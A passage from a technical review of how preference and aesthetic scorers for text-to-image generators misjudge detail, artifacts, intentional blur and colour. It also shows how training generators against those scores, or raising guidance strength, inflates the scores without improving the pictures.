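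Other measures did penalise the added content. Plain CLIP similarity ranked JoLT last with both versions of CLIP tested, although some prompts were too long for CLIP to process in full. Measures that check the elements of a prompt one by one also ranked it last. VQAScore, for example, gave JoLT an average of 0.63 and ResDiT 0.89, yet people chose JoLT's picture as the better match to the prompt 68% of the time. Koroglu and colleagues suggest that extra objects crowd the requested ones and make individual checks fail. These results are stronger evidence of an unfair penalty than the refined-prompt experiment, because people judged how well the pictures matched their prompts.

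A score based on a generator's confidence in its own pictures can penalise complexity even more strongly. *CANDOR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) studied a score that measures how accurately a generator can identify noise added to a picture it has made. Among pictures for the same prompt, this score had a correlation of −0.75 with the logarithm of compressed file size, so simpler pictures tended to score higher. It was no better than chance at identifying which pictures followed the prompt. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the score reduced the average file size on one set of prompts from 334 to 213 KiB. The clearest penalties for detail therefore come from this score and plain CLIP similarity, neither of which was trained on human preferences.

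### Pictures with and without artifacts

Added detail can also be wrong, such as an extra limb or an impossibly shaped tennis racket. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, assembled 202 pairs of generated pictures to test whether scorers penalise such artifacts. The pictures in each pair shared a prompt, but human annotators had found artifacts in only one. A scorer received one point for scoring the clean picture higher and half a point for a tie.

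| Scorer | Clean picture higher | Tie | Picture with artifacts higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |

(MANIQA and DeQA are models that rate the technical quality of a picture.)

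With 202 pairs, random guessing would give an accuracy between about 43% and 57% in 95% of tests. The 53% for HPS is within that range, so it is no evidence that HPS detects the artifacts. The LAION predictor and MANIQA fall below the range, which means they tended to score the damaged pictures higher. HPS could also be wrong by a wide margin. For a handbag to the left of a toaster, it gave the clean picture 0.2272 and the one with artifacts 0.2896. Multiplied by 100, that gap amounts to a forecast that more than 99% of people would choose the picture with artifacts.

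Small input size alone does not explain the difference, because ImageReward also works at 224 pixels and did much better. Its annotators had to rate whether objects and bodies looked correct, which may have helped. The general vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 80% after Hong and colleagues optimised an instruction telling it to look for artifacts, so at least most of the flaws were detectable.

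The test does not show why the LAION predictor and MANIQA gave damaged pictures higher scores than clean ones. The damaged pictures may have been more colourful, sharper or busier, and Hong and colleagues did not match the pairs on these properties. If they were busier, rewarding detail could explain the higher scores. Measuring colour, sharpness and compressed file size for both pictures in each pair would help test that explanation.

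### Deliberate blur and other unconventional looks

Blur, noise and poor lighting are not flaws when the user has asked for them. HPSv2.1 did little better than guessing in the *Position* test, which included such requests. The researchers rewrote 300 ordinary captions to ask for these effects and others, such as unpleasant colours or negative emotions, then made one picture from each original caption and one from each rewrite. A vision-language judge decided which picture followed the rewritten prompt better, and its decisions agreed well with human ratings (Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

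HPSv3 gave the higher score to the picture that better followed the prompt only 38.1% of the time, which is worse than guessing. For a prompt describing a noisy, badly lit picture with little background detail, it scored the matching picture 0.17 and the conventional one 11.56. MPS was right 70.6% of the time and the original Human Preference Score 83.5%, while plain CLIP, at 91.3%, did better than every preference scorer. Accuracy fell from the original Human Preference Score to HPSv2.1, and again to HPSv3.

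CLIP's good result here and its large penalty for refined prompts may have the same cause. A score that depends mostly on how well the image matches the prompt rewards blur when the prompt requests it and penalises additions the prompt doesn't mention. Training on human choices gives general appearance more weight, so a scorer penalises unrequested detail less but is also more likely to penalise requested blur. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives an example with colour, where HPSv3 scored a colour picture above a black-and-white one although the prompt asked for black and white.

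*Position* also tested 2,928 real photographs with deliberately unconventional looks. The photographs came from AVA, a collection of images from photography websites, and language models were used to select and describe them. Each photograph had two prompts, one that included its style and one that mentioned only its content. A generator made a clean picture from the content-only prompt, and HPSv3 scored this picture and the photograph against the prompt that included the style.

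HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.90 points higher on average. The gap was around 8 points for intentional blur and for extreme exposure, and 13.2 points for the look of degraded film. HPSv3's scores usually range from about 0 to 15, so these differences are very large.

The experiment compared a photograph with a generated picture, so it changed two things at once. HPSv3's training included real photographs, so it is less likely to mark pictures down simply for being photographs, but comparing clean photographs with clean generated pictures would have been a useful control. The researchers report that the gap remained large when they restricted the comparison to pictures from GPT-Image or Nano Banana, two generators whose output looks less polished.

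The conference slides for this work, *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026), show four of the photographs with scores between −6.37 and −8.64. They include a painterly blur, ghostly horses and a dreamlike lake. The slides label these as ImageReward scores, but ImageReward scores usually lie within a few points of zero. The label may be a mistake, so the scores are weak evidence about ImageReward.

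HPSv3 gave blurred photographs low scores, while HPSv2 and PickScore gave blurred faces higher scores. HPSv3's larger input or different underlying model could make it more sensitive to sharpness. The photographs also included many subjects besides faces, and in those images blur can hide the main object instead of smoothing skin.

Paintings also scored low. About 10,000 averaged 5.86 under HPSv3, which would have placed them tenth of 12 on the scorer's August 2025 ranking of image generators. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* received 5.23 and Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73. BLIP matched the paintings to their captions almost perfectly, so unrecognisable content is unlikely to explain the low scores. But the ranking used different prompts, and HPSv3's scores are reliable only for comparing images for the same prompt.

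Some of the unconventional photographs may have scored low because of their mood as well as their blur, faded colour or lack of detail. In another test, the researchers edited happy faces to look angry, fearful or sad while trying to leave everything else unchanged. When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 scored the angry face above the happy one 19% of the time, compared with 96% for BLIP.

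## What happens when generators are trained against a scorer

A scorer's slight preference for strong colour changes how it ranks finished pictures only when they would otherwise score about the same. It can have a much larger effect when developers train a generator to score higher, because training can change every picture the generator makes.

Developers can train a generator against a scorer in several ways. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they generate a few pictures for each prompt, let a scorer pick the best and worst, and train the generator to make pictures like the best one more likely and pictures like the worst one less likely. In policy-gradient reinforcement learning, which includes DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, the generator makes a batch of pictures and training raises the probability of those that scored above average. Methods such as ReFL and DRaFT adjust the generator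 using the scorer's gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the score.

### How training magnifies a small preference

Suppose people's liking for a picture depends on its colour strength, s, as follows:

liking = 4s − 2s²

Liking rises until s = 1 and then falls, much as viewers' ratings did in most of the laboratory experiments on saturation. Suppose also that the scorer's training pictures are spread evenly between s = 0.2 and s = 0.8, where liking is still rising. The best-fitting straight line over that range is

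score = 0.44 + 2s

Its slope of 2 is the slope of the liking curve at the middle of the range, 4 − 4 × 0.5.

The line works well for pictures like those in the training data. It ranks every pair correctly, and its Bradley-Terry predictions are within about four percentage points of people's true choice rates, so a test on held-out votes would reveal almost nothing wrong. But the line keeps rising past the point where people's liking peaks.

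| Colour strength | Human liking | Score | Forecast share choosing it over s = 0.5 | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.44 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.44 | 73% | 62% |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 3.44 | 88% | 50% |
| 2.0 | 0.00 | 4.44 | 95% | 18% |

A generator that starts at 0.5 improves until it reaches 1.0. By 1.5 it has lost all of that improvement, although its score has risen by two points, so the score alone can't be used to decide when to stop training.

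Colour is also easy to change. Suppose a scorer gives 2 points for each unit of improvement in anatomy and 0.3 points for each unit of colour strength. If the same amount of training can either improve anatomy by 0.05 units or strengthen colour by one unit, the anatomy change adds 0.1 to the score and the colour change adds 0.3. Strengthening colour therefore raises the score three times as much, although colour has less than a sixth of the weight of anatomy.

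In a large early experiment, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2 to raise its ImageReward score, using about 1.5 million prompts from real users (*Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, 2024). They describe the resulting pictures as having finer detail, vivid colours and high contrast. People preferred these pictures to the original generator's 80.3% of the time. On one set of prompts, the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.85. That gain corresponds to a predicted preference rate of only 66%, so ImageReward seems to have understated the improvement.

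The researchers also trained the same generator with four other methods. ReFL reached the highest ImageReward score on those prompts, 1.29, but came fourth of the five methods in human preference. Its pictures had too much detail and fine-grained noise. A gentler method, which gives more weight to the original generator's high-scoring pictures, reached only 0.44 but came second. These results show that the highest-scoring generator can be one of the least liked, but they do not cleanly test the curve in the example, because the methods differ in more than how far they raise the score.

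### Preference scores and other rewards

Vivid pictures after training could be a side effect of reinforcement learning rather than of the scorer. Hong and colleagues trained the same generator with several different rewards, which helps distinguish these explanations. They used Janus-Pro-1B, a small model that can both interpret and generate images. One reward was HPS. Another came from Grounding DINO, an object detector, and was higher when the detector found the objects named in the prompt. A third, ORM, came from a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt.

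Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and striking, often over-saturated colours. Training with the detector and ORM rewards produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. The generator and training prompts were the same, so the strong colours probably came from HPS, but Hong and colleagues judged the colours by eye and did not measure saturation.

The scenes may become simpler because a detector usually finds a large, unobstructed object more easily than one in a crowded scene, so removing clutter is an easy way to raise the score. Rewards that ignore appearance can therefore still affect framing and the amount of content in a picture.

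Each reward tended to raise its own kind of score and lower others. Training with HPS also raised the LAION aesthetic score but lowered prompt-matching scores. Training with the detector or ORM lowered both HPS and the LAION score. The HPS-trained model's scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200 of a planned 3,000 or so. Combining HPS with the detector made training more stable, but the pictures still looked over-saturated.

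The results on WISE, a benchmark on which a vision-language judge grades the pictures, are more favourable to HPS.

| Reward used in training | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Object detector | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| ORM | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

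Training on HPS raised the realism grade, even though Hong and colleagues describe the pictures as unrealistic. Janus-Pro-1B is a weak generator, so general improvements may have outweighed the damage from excessive colour. HPS also produced the largest gain in aesthetics but a smaller gain in realism than ORM, possibly because strong colours made the pictures more attractive but less lifelike. The judge may also favour vivid pictures, as HPS does, in which case its aesthetics grades would overstate the benefit.

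### The same scorers on two inpainting models

Yuan and colleagues used DPO to train two inpainting models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill. Two vision-language models, GPT-4 and Qwen3-VL, then rated the colour of the results.

| Inpainting model | Judge | Colour after training with HPSv2 | Colour after training with PickScore | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | GPT-4 | 81.3 | 70.6 | 10.6 |
| BrushNet | Qwen3-VL | 85.6 | 82.5 | 3.0 |
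| FLUX.1 Fill | GPT-4 | 71.0 | 69.8 | 1.2 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | Qwen3-VL | 81.7 | 81.4 | 0.3 |

Both judges, GPT-4 and Qwen3-VL, gave higher colour ratings to the models trained with HPSv2, and the gap was much larger for BrushNet in both sets of ratings. But GPT-4's gaps are more than three times as large as Qwen3-VL's, so the ratings show the direction of the difference more reliably than its size.

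Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models to their original styles, which were vibrant for BrushNet and plain for FLUX.1 Fill. In the invented example, raising colour strength by 0.5 moves a plain generator from 0.5 to 1.0 and raises liking from 1.5 to 2.0. The same change moves a vivid generator from 1.0 to 1.5 and lowers liking from 2.0 to 1.5. Training against a scorer that favours strong colour can therefore improve one generator and make another worse.

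GPT-4's overall ratings of the pictures, out of 100, are consistent with this explanation.

| Model and benchmark | Original model | Trained with HPSv2 | Trained with PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet, BrushBench | 79.4 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| BrushNet, EditBench | 57.0 | 57.7 | 59.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill, BrushBench | 83.9 | 84.7 | 84.2 |
| FLUX.1 Fill, EditBench | 67.0 | 68.2 | 67.1 |

PickScore helped BrushNet more than HPSv2 did, but HPSv2 helped FLUX.1 Fill more. The advantage of HPSv2 on FLUX.1 Fill is small relative to the variation in GPT-4's average for the same model, which was about 0.4 points between repeated evaluations. The scorers also led to different brightness and composition, so colour may account for only part of either result.

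There are two other possible reasons for the small colour gap on FLUX.1 Fill. First, training may have changed that model less. With the default settings, training on HPSv2's choices raised BrushNet's HPSv2 score by 0.31 on BrushBench but FLUX.1 Fill's by only 0.13. Second, the learning rates may have differed. Yuan and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for some experiments, and chose a learning rate 100 times higher with HPSv2 than with PickScore for BrushNet, but only 10 times higher for FLUX.1 Fill. If the models rated for colour used these tuned settings, some of BrushNet's large gap would be due to the higher learning rate rather than its vivid style.

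The clearest sign of overshooting came when the researchers trained on more HPSv2-selected data. Scores from HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and the LAION predictor improved, but GPT-4's ratings fell sharply in the later stages. GPT-4 is an imperfect substitute for people, though it agreed with human choices on 86% of 500 inpainting pairs, compared with 82% for HPSv2 and 80% for PickScore.

### Higher scores and lower human ratings on FLUX

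Human ratings show the same conflict in a general text-to-image generator. In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev with five methods, using HPSv2.1 as the reward. Five trained annotators per prompt then graded pictures for 500 prompts as excellent, good, pass or fail. The last three columns give the percentage of "excellent" grades.

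| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original FLUX) | 0.289 | 22.67 | 1.115 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 1.195 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 22.93 | 1.178 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 4.7 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 1.218 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 23.03 | 1.223 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 23.04 | 1.118 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.4 |

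Training with DanceGRPO raised the average HPSv2.1 score from 0.289 to 0.297. Multiplied by 100, the difference is 0.8, which corresponds to a prediction that 69% of people would prefer the new images. But the share of images rated excellent overall fell from 5.3% to 3.7%. Shen and colleagues noticed excessive gloss and hard highlights along the edges of objects in the new images.

Checking the result with PickScore or ImageReward would not have revealed the problem, because both scores also rose with DanceGRPO. Their gains were small, corresponding to predicted win rates of only about 53%. PickScore rose even though its preferences had seemed opposite to HPSv2's in the inpainting experiments.

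The fall from 5.3% to 3.7% is uncertain because five people graded each picture, and their grades will often agree. If all 2,500 grades per method were independent, the difference would be about 2.7 standard errors. Counting each prompt only once reduces it to about 1.2, which could easily be chance. Overall ratings also fell with ReFL, DRaFT-LV and Direct-Align, which strengthens the case that raising the HPSv2.1 score did not help, although these comparisons are not independent because they all use the same original FLUX pictures.

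SRPO raised the share of excellent grades to 29.4% without changing HPSv2.1. Its reward is the difference between a picture's scores under desired and undesired descriptions, such as "realistic" and its opposite, rather than the ordinary score. Direct-Align, which uses the same basic training procedure with the ordinary score, did not produce this improvement, so the change in the reward was probably responsible. HPSv2.1's ordinary score did not show that the pictures had become much better.

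HPSv2.1 does contain some information about the glossy look. Shen and colleagues also compared the scores it gave with "Realistic photo" and with "CG Render" (computer graphics) added before the prompt. On this measure, SRPO scored 0.505, FLUX 0.463 and DanceGRPO 0.414, which matches the order of their human realism ratings. But ReFL scored 0.470, above the original FLUX, even though people rated its pictures as less realistic than FLUX's.

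The grading rules favoured SRPO to some extent. Annotators had to lower the realism grade for oily surfaces, over-saturated colours or overly simple textures, the faults SRPO was designed to remove. They also graded each picture against the others, so SRPO's success may have lowered the other methods' grades. A fault in realism alone ruled out an overall grade of excellent, which required excellent grades in every category. The aesthetics rules did not mention over-saturation, yet the aesthetics grade rose almost as much as the realism grade. The annotators therefore probably preferred SRPO's pictures for more than their lack of the listed faults, but ordinary viewers might have shown a smaller preference.

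### Why surface appearance changes first

A diffusion generator starts from noise and removes it in steps. The early steps mainly determine the layout, and the later ones add texture and colour. ReFL and DRaFT train only the later steps, because calculating gradients through the whole process is unstable and takes a lot of computing resources. This training can therefore do little to improve the layout, and it raises the score mostly by changing texture and colour.

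Shen and colleagues trained versions of FLUX with PickScore on the earliest quarter of the noise levels, the latest quarter, or the full range. For each of 200 prompts, annotators compared one image from each version and marked the worst if any was too saturated, too smooth or lacking in detail. They marked the version trained on the latest quarter most often by far. They also often marked the version trained on the full range, since its training included the latest quarter.

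The researchers attribute the result to PickScore's preference for smooth pictures. Their question combined saturation with smoothness and loss of detail, so the result cannot show whether PickScore also made colours stronger. But it suggests that the damage from the same scorer can depend on which part of the generator's work it is allowed to change.

### A narrower range of colour and brightness

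Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, measured colour and brightness from the pixels. They trained FLUX in separate runs, with HPSv2.1 as the reward, then gave it 800 prompts that specified saturation, contrast or brightness, such as muted colours or dim lighting. For each picture they computed average HSV saturation, average HSV brightness and the standard deviation of grey levels, which is RMS contrast. They then calculated a Photographic Variance Score:

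PVS = SD(saturation) + SD(brightness) + SD(contrast)

SD is the standard deviation across pictures. A generator that follows the prompts should produce varied pictures, for example from muted to vivid and from dark to bright, which makes PVS high. If every picture has the same look, PVS is zero.

| Generator | HPSv2.1 | PVS | Share of human votes for tonal diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | 0.310 | 0.408 | 26.7% |
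| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.259 | 10.3% |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.168 | 7.7% |

Flow-GRPO had the highest HPSv2.1 score and the narrowest range of tones, with a PVS 59% below that of the original generator. Twenty evaluators compared five generators and voted for the one that best provided the requested variety. Both trained generators received clearly less than the share of about 20% expected by chance, while the original received more.

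Chen and colleagues say that the trained generators often produced overexposed pictures and failed to follow prompts for dark or black-and-white images. PVS does not show the direction of the change, because a generator that made every picture equally pale would also score low. Average saturation, brightness and contrast would show whether the pictures had become more vivid as well as more alike.

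The loss of variety matters even if viewers like the new look. A generator can win most comparisons on ordinary prompts by making every picture bright and colourful, but it fails anyone who wants something else. SRPO only reduced this problem. In Chen and colleagues' runs, its PVS was 0.352, still below the original's.

### Tints attributed to particular scorers

Shen and colleagues report that optimising for HPSv2 makes images reddish, optimising for PickScore makes them purple, and optimising for ImageReward makes them overexposed. They make this claim in one sentence and give no measurements of hue or exposure. Other experiments only partly support it.

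| Scorer | Reported look | Related evidence |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | Reddish | In edited photographs of faces, HPSv2.1's score tended to rise with rosier cheeks. Descriptions of trained generators mention strong colour and gloss more than red. |
| PickScore | Purple | Repeated selection with PickScore led to excessive saturation, but inpainting models trained with it had muted colours. |
| ImageReward | Overexposed | Zhang and colleagues describe vivid, high-contrast pictures. Chen and colleagues saw overexposure after training on HPSv2.1 instead. |

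The evidence on hue is especially limited. Mingyang Xu's edits rotated all the hues together, so the scores don't show whether any scorer favours red or purple.

A tint could also be partly accidental. If hue barely affects the score, training does little to preserve the original colours, and small differences in the starting model or training settings could shift them in one direction. Repeating the training with several generators and random seeds would show whether the same tint returned. Comparing the average hue and the share of pure white pixels before and after training, for the same prompts, would show how strong the tint was.

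### Selecting training data with aesthetic predictors

Scorers can influence a generator before it is trained to raise a score, because developers often use an aesthetic predictor to choose its training pictures. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used 12 million pictures from a LAION collection, selected with an aesthetic score threshold of 6. They mixed ordinary training on these pictures with training on ImageReward to stop the generator from drifting too far. Without the ordinary training, the generator's pictures became grainier and less realistic. But any bias in the aesthetic predictor would also have affected the pictures meant to keep the generator realistic.

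Selecting images by score can make a collection noticeably brighter even if score and brightness are only weakly correlated. Suppose the correlation is 0.3, both properties follow a bell curve, and developers keep the top-scoring tenth of the images. The average score of the selected images is then 1.75 standard deviations above the original average. Their average brightness is 0.3 × 1.75, or about 0.53, standard deviations above the original average, and about 70% of them are brighter than that average.

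Filtering can only choose among existing pictures, a limit that training against a scorer doesn't have. The effects of filtering can still add to those of later training. A generator that learns from unusually bright pictures starts closer to the point where more brightness becomes unpleasant, and training it against a scorer that also rewards brightness may then push it past that point.

Krea, a company that makes image-generation tools, blames aesthetic predictors for part of the "AI look", a common name for shiny, bright pictures with waxy skin and heavily blurred backgrounds. While developing FLUX.1 Krea [dev] with Black Forest Labs, it found LAION's predictor to be highly biased towards women, blurred backgrounds, overly soft textures and bright images. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the model's announcement, describes oversaturated textures as a known issue in text-to-image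 generation. A July 2025 post, reproduced in The Decoder's *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea*, advertises pictures without blown-out highlights. These statements show that developers recognise the problem, but they are also advertising, and they don't measure how much of the look comes from filtering.

Xu found that the LAION predictor strongly penalised blur, but Xu blurred the whole picture, including the face. A sharp face against a soft background is a common convention in portrait photography, so a predictor trained on people's ratings could easily favour blurred backgrounds while penalising blur across the whole picture.

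Krea used aesthetic filters more cautiously for its next family of models. Lee, Millon and colleagues argue in *Krea 2 Technical Report* that such filters can misclassify deliberate softness or motion blur as poor quality. They used aesthetic and quality scores only to remove extremely poor pictures, not to show the generator high-scoring ones more often. They also excluded AI-generated pictures from the initial training data, because even a small proportion biased the results.

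Early versions of Krea 2 often produced pictures with high saturation and poor textures. This happened before the developers trained the generator on preferences or rewards, so scorers cannot be the only cause of over-saturated pictures. Fine-tuning on a small, hand-picked set of attractive pictures helped correct both faults. Selecting pictures for their appeal therefore does not always make a generator more vivid, and the effect depends on who or what selects them.

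Krea 2's developers later used rewards as well, including their own aesthetic scorer, and found that the effects extended beyond the image generator. They trained a separate language model to expand short prompts into detailed descriptions, and based its reward partly on the quality of the resulting pictures. Such a model can learn to give many different requests the same safe, high-scoring style. When Lee and colleagues reduced the reward for variety too far, the pictures quickly became more alike, even though this training changed only the wording of the prompts.

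## How guidance strength and image style distort comparisons between generators

Most diffusion generators have a setting called the guidance scale, and raising it can increase a generator's reward model scores without any training. A higher setting makes images match the prompt more closely and also makes their colours stronger. A researcher who compares two methods at different guidance scales can therefore mistake the effect of this setting for a better method. Human votes don't rely on reward models, but a generator can still win them with a striking style.

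### Classifier-free guidance

At each step, a diffusion generator predicts the noise in an unfinished picture and removes some of it. With classifier-free guidance, it makes one prediction with the prompt (ε_cond) and one without it (ε_uncond), then combines them:

ε = ε_uncond + ω(ε_cond − ε_uncond)

Here ω is the guidance scale. A scale of 1 gives the prediction with the prompt, and a higher scale exaggerates the difference the prompt makes.

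The difference between the predictions with and without the prompt includes colour as well as content. Each noise prediction implies a predicted picture, and the guidance formula also applies to that picture's values. Suppose the prompt is "a red apple", and the generator predicts that one pixel's red value exceeds its green value by 10 without the prompt and by 30 with it. A guidance scale of 5.5 raises the gap to 10 + 5.5 × 20 = 120, and a scale of 10 raises it to 210. A scale of 15 gives 310, but the largest possible gap is 255. Guidance therefore makes the apple both more definite and redder, and at high scales it can push colours to their limits. Real generators spread the process over many steps and usually work on a compressed version of the picture, so the effect is less extreme than it is here.

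### Scores at different guidance scales

*Guidance Matters* reports HPSv2 scores for four SDXL pictures of "an astronaut riding a horse". The score rises from 31.45 at a guidance scale of 5.5 to 32.23 at 10, 32.57 at 15 and 32.60 at 20. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the total gain predicts that 76% of people would prefer the picture made at 20 to the one made at 5.5. About two-thirds of the gain occurs between 5.5 and 10, and almost none between 15 and 20.

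Besides testing saturation in photographs, the researchers varied the guidance scale for 20 prompts. HPSv2's score tended to rise with guidance for 17 prompts and ImageReward's for 13. By the same calculation as for the photographs, counts at least that high would occur by chance about 0.1% of the time for HPSv2 and 13% for ImageReward. The test is good evidence that HPSv2 tends to favor higher guidance, but only weak evidence that ImageReward does.

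Average scores show the size of the effect better. The table covers SDXL with ordinary guidance on DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts.

| Guidance scale | HPSv2 | ImageReward | PickScore | LAION aesthetic predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 (default) | 28.44 | 0.514 | 22.22 | 5.569 |
| 6.04 | 28.66 | 0.584 | 22.30 | 5.581 |
| 6.13 | 28.66 | 0.592 | 22.30 | 5.588 |
| 7.42 | 28.53 | 0.629 | 22.28 | 5.521 |
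| 7.44 | 28.84 | 0.657 | 22.34 | 5.603 |
| 8.24 | 28.95 | 0.643 | 22.36 | 5.584 |
| 8.89 | 29.05 | 0.718 | 22.40 | 5.600 |
| 11.94 | 28.64 | 0.556 | 22.13 | 5.538 |
| 13.56 | 29.23 | 0.770 | 22.36 | 5.609 |

Guidance scales of 7.42 and 7.44 should give nearly identical images, yet their HPSv2 averages differ by 0.31. At 11.94, all four scores are lower than at the scales on either side. Something besides the guidance scale must have differed between runs, perhaps the random seeds or the sampling procedure.

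In the remaining rows, all three scores clearly rise with guidance. From 5.5 to 8.89, the HPSv2 score rises by 0.61, which corresponds to a predicted 65% of people preferring the images made with stronger guidance. The gains in ImageReward and PickScore correspond to much weaker preferences, 55% and 54%.

The paper is inconsistent about PickScore. A figure caption lists it as one of two exceptions to the tendency for scores to rise with guidance, but the discussion includes it among the scorers that guidance affects strongly. The DrawBench averages suggest an effect between these two, since they rise slightly up to a guidance scale of about 9 and do not rise further.

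The paper also reports averages for Pick-a-Pic and HPD, the prompt set of HPDv2, but the two sets of averages are identical in every cell. Different prompts could not produce such a match, and the win rates for the two prompt sets differ, so one set of averages is probably a copying error. The DrawBench averages don't have this problem.

### The effective guidance scale

Since 2023, researchers have proposed many alternatives to ordinary guidance. Some implicitly strengthen guidance, which alone could raise their scores. *Guidance Matters* measures how much ordinary guidance each method contains and compares the method with ordinary guidance of the same strength.

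Let Δ = ε_cond − ε_uncond be the direction of ordinary guidance, and let ε* be the noise that the new method ends up using. The researchers split ε* into three parts:

ε* = ε_uncond + ω_e Δ + r

The remainder r is perpendicular to Δ, so it contains no ordinary guidance. Its dot product with Δ must be zero:

⟨ε* − ε_uncond − ω_e Δ, Δ⟩ = 0

Solving for ω_e gives the effective guidance scale:

ω_e = ⟨ε* − ε_uncond, Δ⟩ / ⟨Δ, Δ⟩

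In a two-dimensional example, let Δ = (3, 4) and ε* − ε_uncond = (26, 18). The dot product is 26 × 3 + 18 × 4 = 150, and ⟨Δ, Δ⟩ is 25, so the effective scale is 6. Ordinary guidance accounts for 6 × (3, 4) = (18, 24), which leaves a remainder of (8, −6). A method with these values might be advertised with a scale of 4, even though it contains as much ordinary guidance as a scale of 6.

Some methods change the unfinished image directly instead of the noise prediction. For these, the researchers calculate which noise prediction would have led to the same next step and apply the formula to it. They then average the effective scale over all steps.

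To evaluate a new method, the researchers first compute its win rate, which is how often a scorer rates its picture above one made with ordinary guidance at the default scale. They then raise ordinary guidance to the method's effective scale and compute the win rate again. A large drop in the win rate means that much of the original advantage came from stronger guidance.

### Win rates before and after matching

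The table gives HPSv2 win rates for eight methods applied to SDXL, whose default guidance scale was 5.5. The evaluation used 100 Pick-a-Pic prompts and 3,200 HPD prompts.

| Method | Effective scale on Pick-a-Pic | Pick-a-Pic: default | Pick-a-Pic: matched | HPD: default | HPD: matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 13.51 | 90% | 74% | 91% | 72% |
| CFG++ | 8.91 | 82% | 68% | 83% | 66% |
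| SAG | 8.14 | 75% | 59% | 80% | 64% |
| TDG | 8.27 | 62% | 48% | 67% | 47% |
| PAG | 5.98 | 61% | 48% | 68% | 65% |
| SEG | 6.10 | 60% | 56% | 70% | 66% |
| FreeU | 7.47 | 52% | 42% | 63% | 50% |
| APG | 15.05 | 20% | 20% | 18% | 19% |

Z-Sampling repeatedly removes noise with normal guidance and adds it back with weaker guidance, or none. Adding the noise back does not fully undo the prompt's effect, so the prompt's influence accumulates. On Pick-a-Pic, this gives an effective guidance scale of 13.51, about two and a half times the default. Z-Sampling beats ordinary guidance on 90% of prompts when ordinary guidance uses the default scale, but on 74% when it uses the matching higher scale. Z-Sampling's lead over an even split shrinks from 40 percentage points to 24, so stronger guidance accounts for about two-fifths of the original lead.

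The 74% figure comes from 100 prompts, so its margin of error is about nine points. The result on HPD is almost the same, and HPD has enough prompts for a margin under two points.

Even the remaining advantage may be overstated. On DrawBench, Z-Sampling is matched with the row at guidance scale 11.94, which scored unusually low for its scale. Z-Sampling's average of 29.21 is 0.57 above that row but only 0.16 above ordinary guidance at 8.89. However, Z-Sampling uses a different noise schedule from most of the other methods. If the row at 11.94 used the same schedule, its low score might be normal for that schedule and the comparison fair.

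PAG's results show how noisy the smaller test, Pick-a-Pic, is. PAG pushes the picture away from a prediction that the generator makes with disturbed attention. Its effective scale is only slightly above the default, so matching scales should change its win rate little. Yet the win rate drops by 13 points on Pick-a-Pic, compared with about four on HPD.

With the older Stable Diffusion 2.1, Z-Sampling's win rate on Pick-a-Pic fell from 90% to 60% after matching. With the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, its win rate was only 40% even at the default scale. The researchers suggest that a strong generator leaves less for a new guidance method to improve.

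Higher guidance did not always raise HPSv2's scores. With Stable Diffusion 2.1 on DrawBench, the average score rose from 27.09 at the default scale of 5.5 to 27.80 at about 9, then fell to 27.06 at 10.5. The runs may also have differed in other ways, but the drop suggests that HPSv2 gives lower scores once very strong guidance degrades a weaker generator's images enough.

### A method designed to exploit the scorers

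The researchers designed one of the eight methods, transcendent diffusion guidance (TDG), to show how easily a method can appear successful. TDG randomly blanks out half the tokens (words or word pieces) in a prompt. The generator makes a prediction from this weakened prompt, and TDG combines that prediction with the two ordinary ones.

The formula multiplies the guidance scale as well as introducing what looks like a new idea. With the researchers' settings for SDXL, the ordinary guidance term alone has a weight of 5.5 × 1.8 × 2.6/3.6 = 7.15. Another term pushes the picture away from the weakened prompt, usually in much the same direction, and the measured effective scale is about 8.3. The researchers chose these settings by searching for the highest HPSv2 win rate.

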